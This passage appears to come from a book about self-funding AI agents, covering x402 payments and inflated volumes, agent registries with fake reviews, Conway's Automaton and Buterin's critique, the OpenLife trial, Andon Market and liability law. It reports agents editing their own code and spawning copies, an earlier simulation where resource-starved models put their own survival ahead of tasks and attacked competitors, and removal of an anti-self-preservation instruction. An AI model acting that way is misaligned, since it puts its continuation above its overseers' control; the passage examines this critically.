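Spore.fun's agents could pay Phala for computing in cryptocurrency, but most companies that sell data or software expect customers to have an account and a card. In 2025 and 2026 several companies built payment systems that programs can use as customers. The most widely used is x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the internet company Cloudflare developed. It launched in May 2025, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that manages open-source projects, now oversees it.

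### A purchase through x402

The name comes from the numbered codes that web servers send, such as 404 for a missing page. According to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, engineers reserved code 402, "Payment Required", in 1997 for a time when paying for content online would be routine. Card fees were too high for such small payments. Allen and colleagues add that people found it tiring to judge whether each item was worth a few cents. A program can make that judgement quickly, and its user can set one spending policy instead of approving every payment.

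Suppose the drawing agent wants a reference photograph that costs 5 cents:

1. The agent asks the photo library's server for the picture.
2. The server replies "402 Payment Required" and gives the price and the address to pay.
3. The agent signs an authorisation to move 5 cents in USDC from its wallet to that address, and repeats the request with the authorisation attached.
4. The server forwards the authorisation to a facilitator, a company that checks it.
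5. The server prepares the picture. The facilitator then submits the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the network fee.
6. Once the payment is on the ledger, the server sends the picture.

Like a cheque, the authorisation names the amount and the payee, so the facilitator cannot redirect the money, though it can refuse to process the payment. The agent doesn't need ETH for fees or an account with the library.

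Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A402* that neither side is fully protected. The library prepares the picture before it has the money, and a dishonest library could take the money and send nothing. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) find in *SoK* that two rival systems also authorise payments without establishing that the seller did the work. Losing 5 cents matters little, because the agent can avoid that library in future, but losing $500 on a commission would matter a great deal. Li and colleagues propose an alternative in which the payment goes through only if the seller's program, running in a TEE, has done the work and delivered the result. The buyer would then have to trust the chip's maker.

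### Who stays in charge of the wallet

Any wallet that can produce a valid signature can pay through x402, so the system works for agents with a sealed key as well as for agents that work for an owner. Conway, a 2026 project whose agents must earn their running costs or stop, uses x402. The wallets that large companies sell are mostly for agents with owners.

Coinbase released its Agentic Wallets in February 2026. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents* reports that users can cap what an agent spends per session and per payment. According to Catenaa's *Coinbase unveils Agentic Wallets for AI agents*, users fund and monitor the wallets, while the private keys stay in Coinbase's infrastructure. Unlike a sealed agent, an agent with such a wallet can spend only what its user allows.

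Cloudflare has announced a similar design. Each agent gets a virtual wallet, and the owner of the main account wallet sets its spending cap. Cloudflare argues that a cap gives an agent more freedom, because the owner can let it try dozens of unfamiliar services without approving each purchase. That seems right for everyday errands, but the agent is still spending the owner's money on the owner's terms.

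Circle's main contribution is USDC, whose smart contract accepts the signed authorisations that x402 relies on. Circle also offers Nanopayments, which *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) classes as infrastructure for carrying out payments. An agent could use USDC as easily without an owner as with one, but Circle can freeze the coins of almost every agent that pays through x402. By one count, USDC made up 99.6% of the money that had moved through x402.

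Some rival standards are designed for human customers. Google's AP2 checks that a user authorised an agent's purchases, and ACP, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, lets a user buy from a shop during a conversation with an AI assistant. The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, is closer to x402 because it lets machines pay each other for services.

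### What 136.7 million payments contained

Companies usually measure the use of x402 by counting payments. Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone* reports more than 100 million "agentic transactions" on the Base network within about three quarters. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines what such counts include.

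One study of USDC payments on Base covered the 280 days from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. It counted a payment as x402 if it used a signed authorisation and went through one of 30 known facilitators. It found 136,708,672 such payments worth $44.1 million, an average of 32 cents each.

The usual signs of fake trading are of little help here. Real agents also pay at machine speed, often in identical tiny amounts, and from wallets that a single company has funded. Ling and colleagues therefore asked whether the money ever reached anybody else. They traced who had funded the paying wallets and where the sellers sent their takings. Wallets that shared an unusual funder, or had addresses too similar to be a coincidence, went into the same cluster. They then sorted every payment into one of three groups:

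| Group | Test | Share of payments | Value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet paid itself, or the money circulated in a closed cluster and never left | 21.2% | $23.9 million | 54.1% |
| Internal | Payer and seller were in the same cluster, but some money left it | 63.8% | $7.4 million | 16.8% |
| Unattributed | The seller was outside the payer's cluster, or the payer had no known cluster | 15.0% | $12.8 million | 29.1% |

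Three wallets made 27 million payments to themselves in November 2025, and all stopped within the same two seconds. The largest internal cluster belonged to a service that advertises as lnpay. One funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each, and those wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's address. The address collected $415,765 and sent 98.3% of it back to the funder. Ling and colleagues did not call these payments fictitious, because the remaining $6,917, about a fiftieth of a cent per payment, left the cluster.

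Payments like these are cheap to make because facilitators pay the network fees. They can also be rewarding, since public rankings list services by the number of payments they complete, and some tokens are promoted on the same figure. Ling and colleagues estimate that anyone could reproduce the whole count for about $355,583 in fees, or roughly a quarter of a cent per payment. The largest sustained fall in activity began on 1 January 2026, when the dominant facilitator started charging per payment. Some of the big clusters were closing down around the same time, so the fee may not have been the only cause.

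Payments were also concentrated in time, with 107 million of the 136.7 million made in November and December 2025. Between October and December, the number of paying wallets fell from about 175,000 to 47,000, while payments per wallet rose from 23 to 920. When a service is gaining customers, the number of paying wallets normally rises and payments per wallet fall.

### How much of it was real

Ledger data can only put limits on genuine trade. The upper limit is $20.3 million, the value of all payments that Ling and colleagues did not prove fictitious. The lower figure is $187,861, the value of the unattributed payments that reached a service listed in Coinbase's public catalogue of x402 sellers. Over 280 days, that is between $671 and about $72,000 a day, enough to cover the running costs of between 63 and about 6,800 drawing agents at $10.60 a day each.

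The gap is so wide because the ledger records payments but not what the payer received. An internal cluster might be an operator inflating its numbers, or a company that manages wallets for real customers and settles their bills among its own addresses. An unattributed payment might come from an unrelated buyer, or from the seller, using a wallet nobody has linked to them. Even the $187,861 could include some payments sellers made to themselves. Payments to a real service that never joined the catalogue count towards the upper limit but not the lower one. Ling and colleagues make no claims about anyone's intentions or about business outside the blockchain.

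Their main finding doesn't depend on any single cluster. When they gave the benefit of the doubt to every cluster supported by only one kind of evidence, fictitious and internal payments still made up 72% of the total, down from 85% in the main count. They also trained software to classify the unattributed payers by their behaviour, and it flagged 88% of them as probably manufactured. This evidence is much weaker because the software learned from people's guesses about what fake traffic looks like.

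The catalogue listed 25,163 services on Base, but their sellers used only 811 distinct payment addresses. Of those, 624 had ever received a payment, 249 had earned at least $10, and 97 had earned at least $100. The median earnings of the 624 were $3.96. Two addresses accounted for 77% of the listings and had earned about $2,234 in total.

Wallets that paid the catalogue's independent services were usually active for only part of the day, while those in the clusters paid at a nearly constant rate around the clock. The most plausible customers therefore seem to follow a human daily schedule. They may well be programs, but probably ones that start work when a person asks them to.

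### A study that found an active market

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion about the same network in *The Web4 Agent Economy*. In the 30 days to early August 2026, they counted 11.64 million x402 payments on Base, worth $639,049 in total, from 16,892 buyers to 84,314 sellers. They describe "an active payment market" of frequent, low-value payments.

The two studies identify x402 payments in much the same way. They cover different periods, but that explains only part of their disagreement. The main reason is that Jin and colleagues did not remove wallets that paid themselves or separate out linked wallets. They counted the payments the system processed, about 388,000 a day, which does not show whether the buyers and sellers were different people.

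Their seller count calls for the same caution. They counted every address that received a payment, and found about a hundred times as many as the 811 in the catalogue in June. Some of the unlisted addresses may belong to private services, but a single operator can also create thousands of addresses. Even if every payment was genuine, the average seller took in $7.58 that month, less than the drawing agent spends in a day.

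Other researchers have tried to filter the totals:

| Source | Networks and period | Payments | Value | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | Nothing |
| Jin and colleagues | Base, 30 days to early August 2026 | 11.6 million | $0.6 million | Nothing |
| Visa | Mostly Base, Solana and Polygon, May 2025 to April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | Known fake and test payments |
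| TRM Labs, all payments | Base, Solana and Polygon, May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | Nothing |
| TRM Labs, likely commerce | Same | Not given | $25.6 million | Self-payments, bulk flows, sellers with fewer than ten buyers |
| TRM Labs, likely agents | Same | Not given | $0.15–1.9 million | Also payers that do not look like agents |

The TRM Labs figures come from *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026). Hodge goes further than the others by examining how many of the payers were AI agents. x402 doesn't require the payer to be an agent, and a script that fetches the same data every hour leaves the same record as an agent that has decided it needs the data. Hodge therefore used two tests. The looser test accepts wallets whose payments average less than a dollar and vary in size. The stricter test also requires several months of activity, and either an entry in a public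 register of agents or payments to more than one seller. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of the likely commerce passed.

These tests may miss real agents, since one that buys the same thing at the same price every day looks like a script. Hodge acknowledges this and estimates that agents spend about $5,000 to $11,000 a month. Each drawing agent costs about $318 a month, so that would pay for 16 to 35 of them.

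The filters may be lenient in other ways, since the $15 million in Visa's summary still includes five times as many payments as Ling and colleagues left unattributed on Base. Base is also becoming less representative of x402 use. Solana Compass' *Solana flips Base in daily x402 transactions for the first time* (2026) reports that Solana had about 70% of monthly x402 volume by mid-August. Less is known about payments on Solana, but in a rougher count by Ling and colleagues, a single address received 65% of all x402 payments there up to June.

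### Registered agents

An agent that buys from strangers needs a way to tell which of them are reliable. ERC-8004, a standard that launched on Ethereum in January 2026, provides public registers for this purpose. In the identity register, each agent is an NFT that points to a file describing its services. Other users can leave feedback about the agent in a second register.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, explain that every entry in the register belongs to the wallet that holds its NFT. Money for the agent goes to that wallet unless the owner names another, and the owner can transfer the NFT. A buyer of the NFT gets the listing, but whoever runs the server still controls the software. The owner could in principle be a program with its own key, because the register requires only a wallet. On Ethereum, however, people registered nearly half the agents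 in batches, and 1% of owners hold 58.5% of all agents there.

A registration does not mean that a working agent exists. By 13 May 2026, Ethereum, Base and BNB Smart Chain had about 173,000 registrations. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file and at least one live service, or roughly 12,000 agents in total. Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 registrations on 26 networks by August.

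Xiong and colleagues found signs of coordinated fake accounts among 73.5% of reviewers of AI agents on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB and 90.6% on Base. Faking or ruining a reputation typically cost 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two networks. Without the suspect reviews, 87% of the rated agents on Base would have no valid feedback left.

The fake accounts also make Base's large share of feedback a weaker sign of activity. Jin and colleagues found that Base had 79% of all feedback but only 10.5% of registrations, and concluded that its users rely on the reputation system far more than others do, but the fake accounts are a simpler explanation. The drawing agent would learn little from a photo library's rating and would do better to buy one picture and see whether it arrives.

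### Crypto, cards or a bank account

The main argument for crypto is that it makes small payments cheaper. Jin and colleagues cite Stripe's standard American card rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents, which would make the fee on a 5-cent photograph about 30 cents, six times the price. Ling and colleagues estimate that the network fee for an x402 payment on Base is about a quarter of a cent. So far, facilitators have usually paid this fee.

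This is an advantage when an agent buys once from each of many sellers. For 400 photographs from 400 libraries, card fees would be about $120 and blockchain fees about $1. But if the agent keeps buying from one library, it can pay $20 in advance by card. The fee is then 88 cents, or 0.22 cents for each of 400 photographs, about the same as the blockchain fee. The library deducts 5 cents from the balance for each photograph without using a payment network.

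MPP lets an agent agree a spending limit in advance and then make many small payments without a ledger entry for each, according to Dune's *Market Data Feeds*. Card companies and banks can use the same method, and Visa has contributed a version of MPP that works with cards. Zhang and colleagues note that Mastercard's Agent Pay authorises every purchase separately, which makes it a poor fit for frequent small payments.

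The other argument for crypto is that a wallet, unlike a bank account, requires no proof of identity. For this reason, *Agent-to-Agent Finance* predicts that agents will experiment with blockchain finance before regulated finance. Crypto's advantage is clearest, and may be decisive, for agents with no owner, but these are the rarest kind. An agent with an owner can use the owner's card or account, and almost all commercial wallets are designed for agents with owners.

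Customers who pay by card and receive nothing can dispute the charge, but x402 payments are final because they are made on a blockchain. Visa acknowledges that the card industry's rules fit agents badly, because they assume one clear order at human speed, not thousands of payments an hour. It is also unclear whether the user, the platform, the model's developer or the merchant should bear the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing. Any rules on money transmission are a separate issue.

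Allen and colleagues think crypto is promising for agents' payments, but write that it still "lacks significant traction" in payments generally. They ask the industry to measure its benefits against those of centralised systems, rather than only showing that agents can pay this way. A fair comparison would include the network fees that facilitators now absorb and the cost of failed deliveries, and would consider prepaid balances as well as single card payments. Even a very large number of x402 payments would not show how crypto compares with centralised systems.

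The amounts that AI agents pay are still tiny. Fortune's *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (2026) cites an estimate by the trading firm Keyrock that agents' payments totalled $73 million in a year. Visa, which processes $14.5 trillion a year, handles that amount in under three minutes. Fortune still expects that the business could grow quickly. Visa predicts that agents will pay by card for ordinary purchases such as flights and in stablecoins for tiny payments between machines. However, Visa earns its money from cards, helped to develop MPP and paid for the research behind its report.

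## 2026: agents told to earn their running costs or stop

Conway, the project whose agents pay their bills through x402, runs each agent only while its wallet has money in it. Sigil Wen, who founded Conway Research, announced the first of these agents, the Automaton, on 17 February 2026. According to CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI*, Wen wrote on X that it was the first AI to earn its own existence, and that it could improve and copy itself without human involvement. Spore.fun had set a similar requirement for its agents in 2024, but they supported themselves by trading their own tokens, while Wen wanted his to find paid work.

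### How the Automaton works

Wen argued that AI models are already capable enough to work for themselves, and that a lack of permission holds them back. ChainCatcher quotes his complaint that even OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running agents around the clock, cannot buy a server or register a web address on its own. The Automaton is supposed to get round this as follows:

1. When it first starts, the program creates an Ethereum wallet and uses it to sign in to Conway's services. The new wallet is empty, so somebody has to put in the first money.
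2. The program rents a server and time on a language model from Conway Cloud, and pays in stablecoins. According to Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, this takes no account and no proof of identity.
3. A timer, which developers call a heartbeat, wakes the program at intervals. It looks for work and checks its balance.
4. If the balance is low, the program spends less. Wu Shuo Blockchain's *Web4 Outlook* (2026) lists three tiers: normal, short of resources, and critical.
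5. At zero, the program stops.

Suppose the drawing agent starts with $100 and earns nothing. At $10.60 a day it would last nine days. If it follows these rules, switching to a cheaper model below $50 and spending $5 a day, then sleeping most of the time below $20 and spending $2 a day, it lasts almost 21 days. (The thresholds are invented.) The extra time helps if a commission is late. But saving money this way also makes it harder to earn any, because a cheaper model probably draws worse pictures and an agent that is mostly asleep answers fewer customers.

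The program can also edit its own code, install tools and change its timer. Logs record these changes, and rate limits restrict them. An agent that makes enough profit can start a child with its own wallet, and Nancy (2026), in *Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course, is Automaton's Web4 experiment*, reports that a child that earns nothing also stops. These features nominally match Level 4 in the scheme of Qu and colleagues. But as long as all the agents rent from Conway Cloud, its operator can stop them, which is the weakness of Level 2.

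### Registrations and income

Nancy reports that more than 18,000 agents had registered within days of the launch. Wen said in an interview that thousands of them kept checking for new versions of the code. Neither number measures how many agents had earned anything from a customer.

Wen was paying part of the bills himself. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of the interview, reports that he loaded server credit $1,000 at a time, that the agents used it up within minutes, and that he had reached the limit on his personal credit cards. If all 18,000 agents had cost as much to run as the drawing agent, they would have needed about $190,000 a day, more than twice the highest estimate of genuine x402 trade on Base.

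He was deliberately vague about which agents made money. He said that those that had found a profitable approach, for example in prediction markets or in selling software, would not advertise it any more than human traders would. That is a fair reason to hide a strategy, but wallets are public, so Conway Research could report how many agents took in more from strangers than they spent, without explaining how.

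The project attracted speculators before it attracted customers. Members of the crypto community launched a token called CONWAY, whose market capitalisation briefly passed $11 million before the price fell sharply. Its promoters said part of the trading fees would go to Wen.

### Buterin's objections

On 19 February Vitalik Buterin replied to Wen on X, "Bro, this is wrong." Buterin had outlined companies run by code in 2013, so he was not objecting to software having money in general.

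Buterin's main worry was what he called the feedback distance between humans and AI. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* explains that the longer people take to see what a system is doing and correct it, the more likely the system is to pursue something they do not want. An owner whose agent has to ask for money each month has a regular chance to look at its work, and loses that chance if the agent earns its own running costs. Buterin thought self-funding agents mostly produced "slop" for now, but that once AI became powerful enough to be dangerous, the approach would maximise the risk of "an irreversible anti-human outcome".

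He also denied that the Automaton was sovereign, because it relied on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. CryptoRank quotes him as accusing Wen of believing that "centralized trust assumptions can be put in a corner and ignored".

Answering the second of these objections would strengthen the first. If OpenAI and Anthropic can cut an agent off, it is less independent, but somebody can still correct it. An Automaton that ran an openly available model on its own rented machines would be more sovereign but harder to correct. Buterin's position is still consistent if he thinks that the goal is wrong and that the marketing was also false. In early 2025 he had already said that AI should work like "mecha suits for the human mind", which strengthen people instead of replacing them.

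In the interview, which took place the same day, Wen argued that it is safer to build such agents in the open, where people can watch how they develop, than in private. TBPN Digest does not record him answering Buterin by name. Openness does help outsiders find faults in the code, but it doesn't let them stop a copy that is already running, and anyone can download the code and remove the logs and limits.

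Other people in the crypto industry defended the experiment. Wei Dai, a research partner at the investment firm 1kx, said it was futile to tell people what not to build and preferred to shape the platforms the agents run on. The developer Nader Dabit said that crypto needed more odd experiments and that bad ideas could fail on their own. Bankless saw merit in both sides and suggested trying such agents in a controlled setting. A group of researchers in Japan tried something similar a month later.

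### Six agents with $600 each

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents that ran on the open internet from late March. The researchers, mostly from the Japanese company Alternative Machine and the University of Tokyo, study artificial life, meaning systems that behave in some ways like living things. They gave each agent $600 to pay for its language model and no task except to keep itself going. Each agent was to stop when its money ran out.

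The first agent, which named itself Sami, writes a blog. Sami openlife's *$600 to Live* (2026) describes the $600 as money for thirty days, or $20 a day. At first the timer woke the agent every five minutes, and it found nothing to do and went back to sleep. Sami openlife's *Week 1* (2026) reports that this used up 85% of the budget. That is about 6 cents for each of 288 wake-ups a day. The researchers then lengthened the interval, which cost nothing and saved more than switching to a cheaper model could have.

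The agents run on OpenClaw, which comes with an instruction not to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources. In late April the researchers removed that instruction and told the agents that they were artificial life. The agents then did much more unprompted, but the researchers made other changes around the same time and cannot say how much of the increase this one caused.

More activity did not bring in more money. None of the six earned enough to keep going, and from 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day. Enterprise DNA, a training company, says in *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* that five agents ran out of money and Sami survived by freelancing, but its account comes from a single thread on X. The paper's account ends in mid-June, so some agents may have stopped after that, but until then the allowance, not freelancing, was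 paying for Sami.

The agent Sami, writing as samiopenlife, reported its spending in *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, but the $2,370 is probably a total of its allowances and not a record of what it spent. Sami gives its energy budget as $30 a day, and 79 days at that rate comes to exactly $2,370. The budget in the paper comes to only about $1,140 by the same date, which is $600 plus 36 days at $15.

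Sami got the $50 in its second week for building a bot for a client. That client may have come through the researchers, because Masumori and colleagues write that no agent earned income outside the tasks they had set until day 85, when a stranger paid $5 for a book of Sami's essays.

Sami's $50 over 79 days is an income of 63 cents a day. Its budget paid for running the language model, which is only the first of the five costs in the break-even formula:

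$$\$0.63 < C_{\text{inf}} \approx \$14 \text{ to } \$30$$

The lower figure spreads the paper's $1,140 over 79 days, and the higher one is Sami's. The agent needed to earn 23 to 47 times as much, even if its server, tools, fees and failed attempts cost nothing. To cover the $15 allowance, Sami would have had to sell three $5 books every day or find another $50 job every three or four days. Cutting costs would not have been enough. Qu and colleagues cite a price of one dollar an hour for a cheap model, and at that price 63 cents a day buys 38 minutes of work.

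The trial is also relevant to Buterin's fear. In an earlier simulation, the same group found that language models short of resources sometimes put their own survival ahead of their assigned task and even attacked competitors. The researchers noticed no such behaviour from the six agents in their twelve weeks online, and the agents did not try to escape their controls. Masumori and colleagues do not treat this as a guarantee of safety, since people watched the agents and could halt any of them. An agent that always receives its allowance is also under less pressure than one that is about to stop.

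### A month of bounties

In August 2026 a developer in Poland gave an agent 21.5 USDC and a server and told it to pay for itself. This account comes from an application for $8,000 on Manifund, a website where people ask donors to fund projects. After a month the agent's wallet held 22.61 USDC, so it had made $1.11.

The applicant estimates the server at about $10 a day and calls the result "roughly 125 times short". But 125 times the agent's $1.11 in earnings is $139, enough for only two weeks. The application mentions a count of listings on 31 August and refers to 3 September as a future date, so the trial could have lasted a full month if it started at the beginning of August. Thirty days of the server would cost about $300, or 270 times what the agent earned. The wallet's balance rose, so the agent did not pay for the server from it. If it had, the original $21.50 would have run out on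 the third day.

The agent seemed reasonably competent. It entered 50 bounties, which are rewards people post for completing a task. Nobody rejected an entry, and it came first twice, once against 128 people. But its entries earned an average of about two cents each.

This case is easier to check than Sami's in one respect, because anyone can look up the wallet's balance on the blockchain. But the cost is an estimate, and the agent drafted much of the application. The applicant also points out that one agent, run by one person, can't show whether agents in general fail to earn their running costs or this one was not good enough.

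There is much less evidence for a third trial. Zhuoran Deng, an independent researcher, describes a framework called PetriLabs in which agents pay real money to stay running and stop permanently when they run out. The description, on a Manifund profile, is evidence that the software exists but not that any agent has supported itself with it.

### Shops that AI runs for a company

Some agents handle far more money than these because a company backs them. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, the AI company Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs let Anthropic's model Claude run a vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office. A later machine in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom was supposed to make a profit by choosing its stock and prices, but according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026), people quickly manipulated it.

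Andon Labs then opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, in April 2026, where an agent called Luna chooses the stock and sets the prices. Shopifreaks' *Andon Labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment into autonomous AI-operated stores* (2026) reports that Luna advertised for staff, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs has since added cafés.

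The early results were poor. The best-known mistake is in the title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). By one point that spring, the shop had taken in only about $2,000, while two full-time workers alone would cost $1,600 a week at an assumed wage of $20 an hour. Axel Backlund, who founded Andon Labs with Lukas Petersson, has said that Luna can do each task involved in running a shop but may lack something more strategic.

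Luna told Sherwood News, "I own and operate Andon Market," but legally a company employs the shop's workers and provides its capital. This makes Luna a useful comparison with Sami. Luna has no trouble with identity checks, because a registered company can sign a lease, open a bank account and hire people. The shop also has passing customers. Luna still struggled, so identity checks cannot fully explain why the other agents failed.

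But Luna does not have to cover its running costs. The founders told Good Morning America (*This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, 2026) that they want to understand how AI models behave in situations they expect to become common. A shop that loses money can still serve that purpose, and its owners can keep it open for as long as they like.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, measures whether agents can do paid work to a professional standard. It contains 240 real projects from freelancers on Upwork, including product designs, videos, floor plans and data analysis. Three human reviewers compare the agent's work with the freelancer's, and the agent passes if a reasonable client would accept its version.

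In late 2025 the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects, or 6 of the 240. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in July 2026 Anthropic's model Fable 5 passed 15.8%, or 38. The Decoder gives an earlier figure of 16.1%, which excludes 22 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the testers finished. Newer models have come out since July, so the best rate is probably higher now.

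Whether an agent could cover its running costs with such work depends on project prices and the cost of each attempt, as well as the passing rate. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives an average price of $632.60 per project and a median of $200. The table multiplies each price by the share of projects the agent passed, and compares the result with the most the testers let it spend on one attempt.

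| Agent | Passed | Expected income per attempt, average price | Expected income per attempt, median price | Spending limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent, late 2025 | 2.5% | $16 | $5 | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $13 | $50 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $17 | $50 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $32 | $150 |

If every attempt reached the limit, Opus 4.8 would roughly break even at the average price and Fable 5 would lose $50 per attempt, although it performs better. The real costs are lower because the testers set the limits so that most projects would finish below them. The calculation also assumes that agents pass expensive projects as often as cheap ones. An agent that could predict which projects it would pass could make a good profit even now, since one accepted project at the average price would pay for four attempts at Fable 5's limit.

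Freelancing is harder than the test in other ways too. The agent receives a finished brief, competes with no one and has no client to talk to. The index leaves out projects that need direct contact with clients or take a long time to judge. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) concludes that even high scores on tests like this would not mean that AI could automate whole professions, because the tasks are too self-contained.

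### What better models would fix

Errors over long tasks are the barrier that better models reduce most clearly. Qu and colleagues worry that an agent builds on its own earlier output, so a small early mistake spoils everything after it. The sixfold rise in the Remote Labor Index suggests that this matters less than it did. The Center for AI Safety also found that projects which took people longer were no harder for the agents. Still, each attempt in that test lasted at most a day, while an agent that supports itself has to avoid ruinous mistakes for months. One of the six agents in Japan ran a command with a software key from an unsolicited email before checking who had sent it. This caused no harm, but an agent with savings in its wallet could lose everything that way.

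Better models waste less money on failed attempts, and the price of a given level of ability keeps falling. But the best model at any moment tends to be expensive, which is why the testers had to give Fable 5 three times the budget of the other models.

The shortage of buyers looks like the most serious barrier, and better models may not help much with it. Sami offered its services on two marketplaces for AI agents. Clients rejected every bid on one, and no jobs appeared on the other. The applicant on Manifund found that nobody had ever signed a contract on OpenTask, a marketplace with 290 agents offering their services. The median listing in the x402 registry earned two cents a month.

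A better model would make these agents better workers, but their customers can rent the same model for the same price. Someone who needs a simple program can ask a chatbot and has little reason to pay an unknown agent. An agent would need something its customers can't easily get for themselves, such as a reputation, private data or, in Botto's case, a story. There is probably a market among the many people who hire freelancers because they want the result and don't want to supervise an AI, and they might buy from an agent that reliably delivered. But that market is on sites such as Upwork, where the freelancers and their clients are people.

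Only a person or a company can get an account on most such sites. Masumori and colleagues created accounts for their agents because sign-up pages require phone numbers and puzzles meant to keep programs out. Two publishing sites, dev.to and Zenn, still closed Sami's accounts within about 40 days, and according to the agent's blog neither gave a reason. A more capable model might solve the puzzles or imitate a human writer more closely, but it would be getting in by deception. Platforms could remove this barrier by admitting agents openly, and a human partner could remove it today by letting an agent use their name.

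Bounties avoid most of these checks because anyone can enter, but they move the risk to the workers, since the poster pays only for the entry they choose. A better model should win more often, but that would not help if the prizes are tiny or the poster never pays, and an agent with no legal standing cannot sue. A smart contract that holds the reward from the start would be a better protection, provided somebody trustworthy decides who has won.

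Agents also have to choose what to do. Masumori and colleagues found that a model that competently solves problems it is given is much weaker at finding problems worth solving for its own upkeep. Backlund's remark about Luna points to the same weakness. Sami ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same generation as a model that passed 4.2% of the Remote Labor Index, so newer models may choose better. But the index cannot show whether they do, because its projects are chosen in advance.

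## 2025–2026: who answers for an agent that nobody owns

An agent that earns almost nothing can still cost other people money. The drawing agent might copy a living artist's work, take payment for portraits it never delivers, or buy photographs from somebody under sanctions. A victim cannot sue the agent, because software has no legal personality.

### Whose act was it?

American law attributes every act of an AI agent to a person or a company, even when neither its user nor its developer intended the act. The lawyer Hoppe (2026) points out in *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?* that an agent can therefore approve a fraudulent payment without being liable for it, and manage assets without owning them.

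*Principals* (D'Souza, 2026) retells the best-known case about a company's use of a chatbot, which comes from Canada. In November 2022 a man asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him to pay full price and claim the discount later, which was not the airline's policy. Air Canada refused the discount and he went to a tribunal, where the airline denied responsibility for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal said this suggested that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and made Air Canada pay.

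Developers can also be sued. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 ruling in which a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a product liability suit brought against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide. The suit could proceed without anyone deciding whether the chatbot was to blame.

Contracts work in a similar way. Suppose the drawing agent accepts $200 from Bob for a portrait. Bob's contract is with Carol, who set up the agent to make such sales. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 already provides that a contract is not invalid merely because an automated program made it, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

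The hard cases concern attribution. If the agent offers Bob 500 portraits for $200, Carol can argue that she never authorised the deal. With a human employee, a court would ask what Carol had told the employee and what Bob could reasonably believe about the employee's authority. Hoppe warns that the doctrines behind these questions assume intent, foreseeability and clear authority, and it is often unclear what authority a person gives a language model by telling it to "sell drawings".

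If Carol has sealed the key and walked away, she can argue that she no longer sells anything. A court might hold her responsible anyway, because she launched the agent. If it did not, the agent would have Bob's $200 and Bob would have nobody to sue.

### Bank accounts, tax numbers and company papers

To deal with ordinary businesses, an agent soon needs an identified human. American banks have to verify who their customers are and, when the customer is a company, who owns or controls it. A company also needs an employer identification number (EIN) for tax, and the application has to name a responsible person.

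Several firms now let an agent do the paperwork for forming a company, but the agent still acts for a person. Meow's *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC* describes how an operator pastes a prompt into a chatbot and answers four questions, including who the beneficial owner will be. The operator then proves their identity, and about fifteen minutes later the agent has a company, bank account and card. In August 2026 doola (2026), which handles company registrations, announced that agents on a platform called Naïve could form companies in all 50 states "on a user's behalf".

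Justice Conder, the developer of an agent called Manfred from the ClawBank project, said that to the company's knowledge no AI agent had previously started and completed the formation of its own corporation. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* reports this cautiously, using words such as "purportedly". The agent's X account, which uses the name of a character from Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, announced that it had an Employer Identification Number (EIN). If it does, the application very probably has a human name on it. Manfred may well have filled in the forms, but that does not make it the owner of the company, any more than a paralegal who files papers owns the client's business.

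### States that rule out AI personality

Some legislatures want to prevent courts from treating software as a person. In 2022 Idaho passed a law denying legal personality to AI, and Utah did the same in 2024.

An Ohio bill, House Bill 469, goes into more detail. It would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from owning property, holding a leadership position in a business or bearing liability, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025), written for the state legislature. It would also forbid marriage to an AI, which earned its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, some mockery on television. According to Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025), the bill's real aim is to stop people from escaping blame by saying that the AI did it.

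The bill is not law. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* lists committee hearings on 21 October and 4 November 2025, and by April 2026 the committee had still not sent the bill to the full House.

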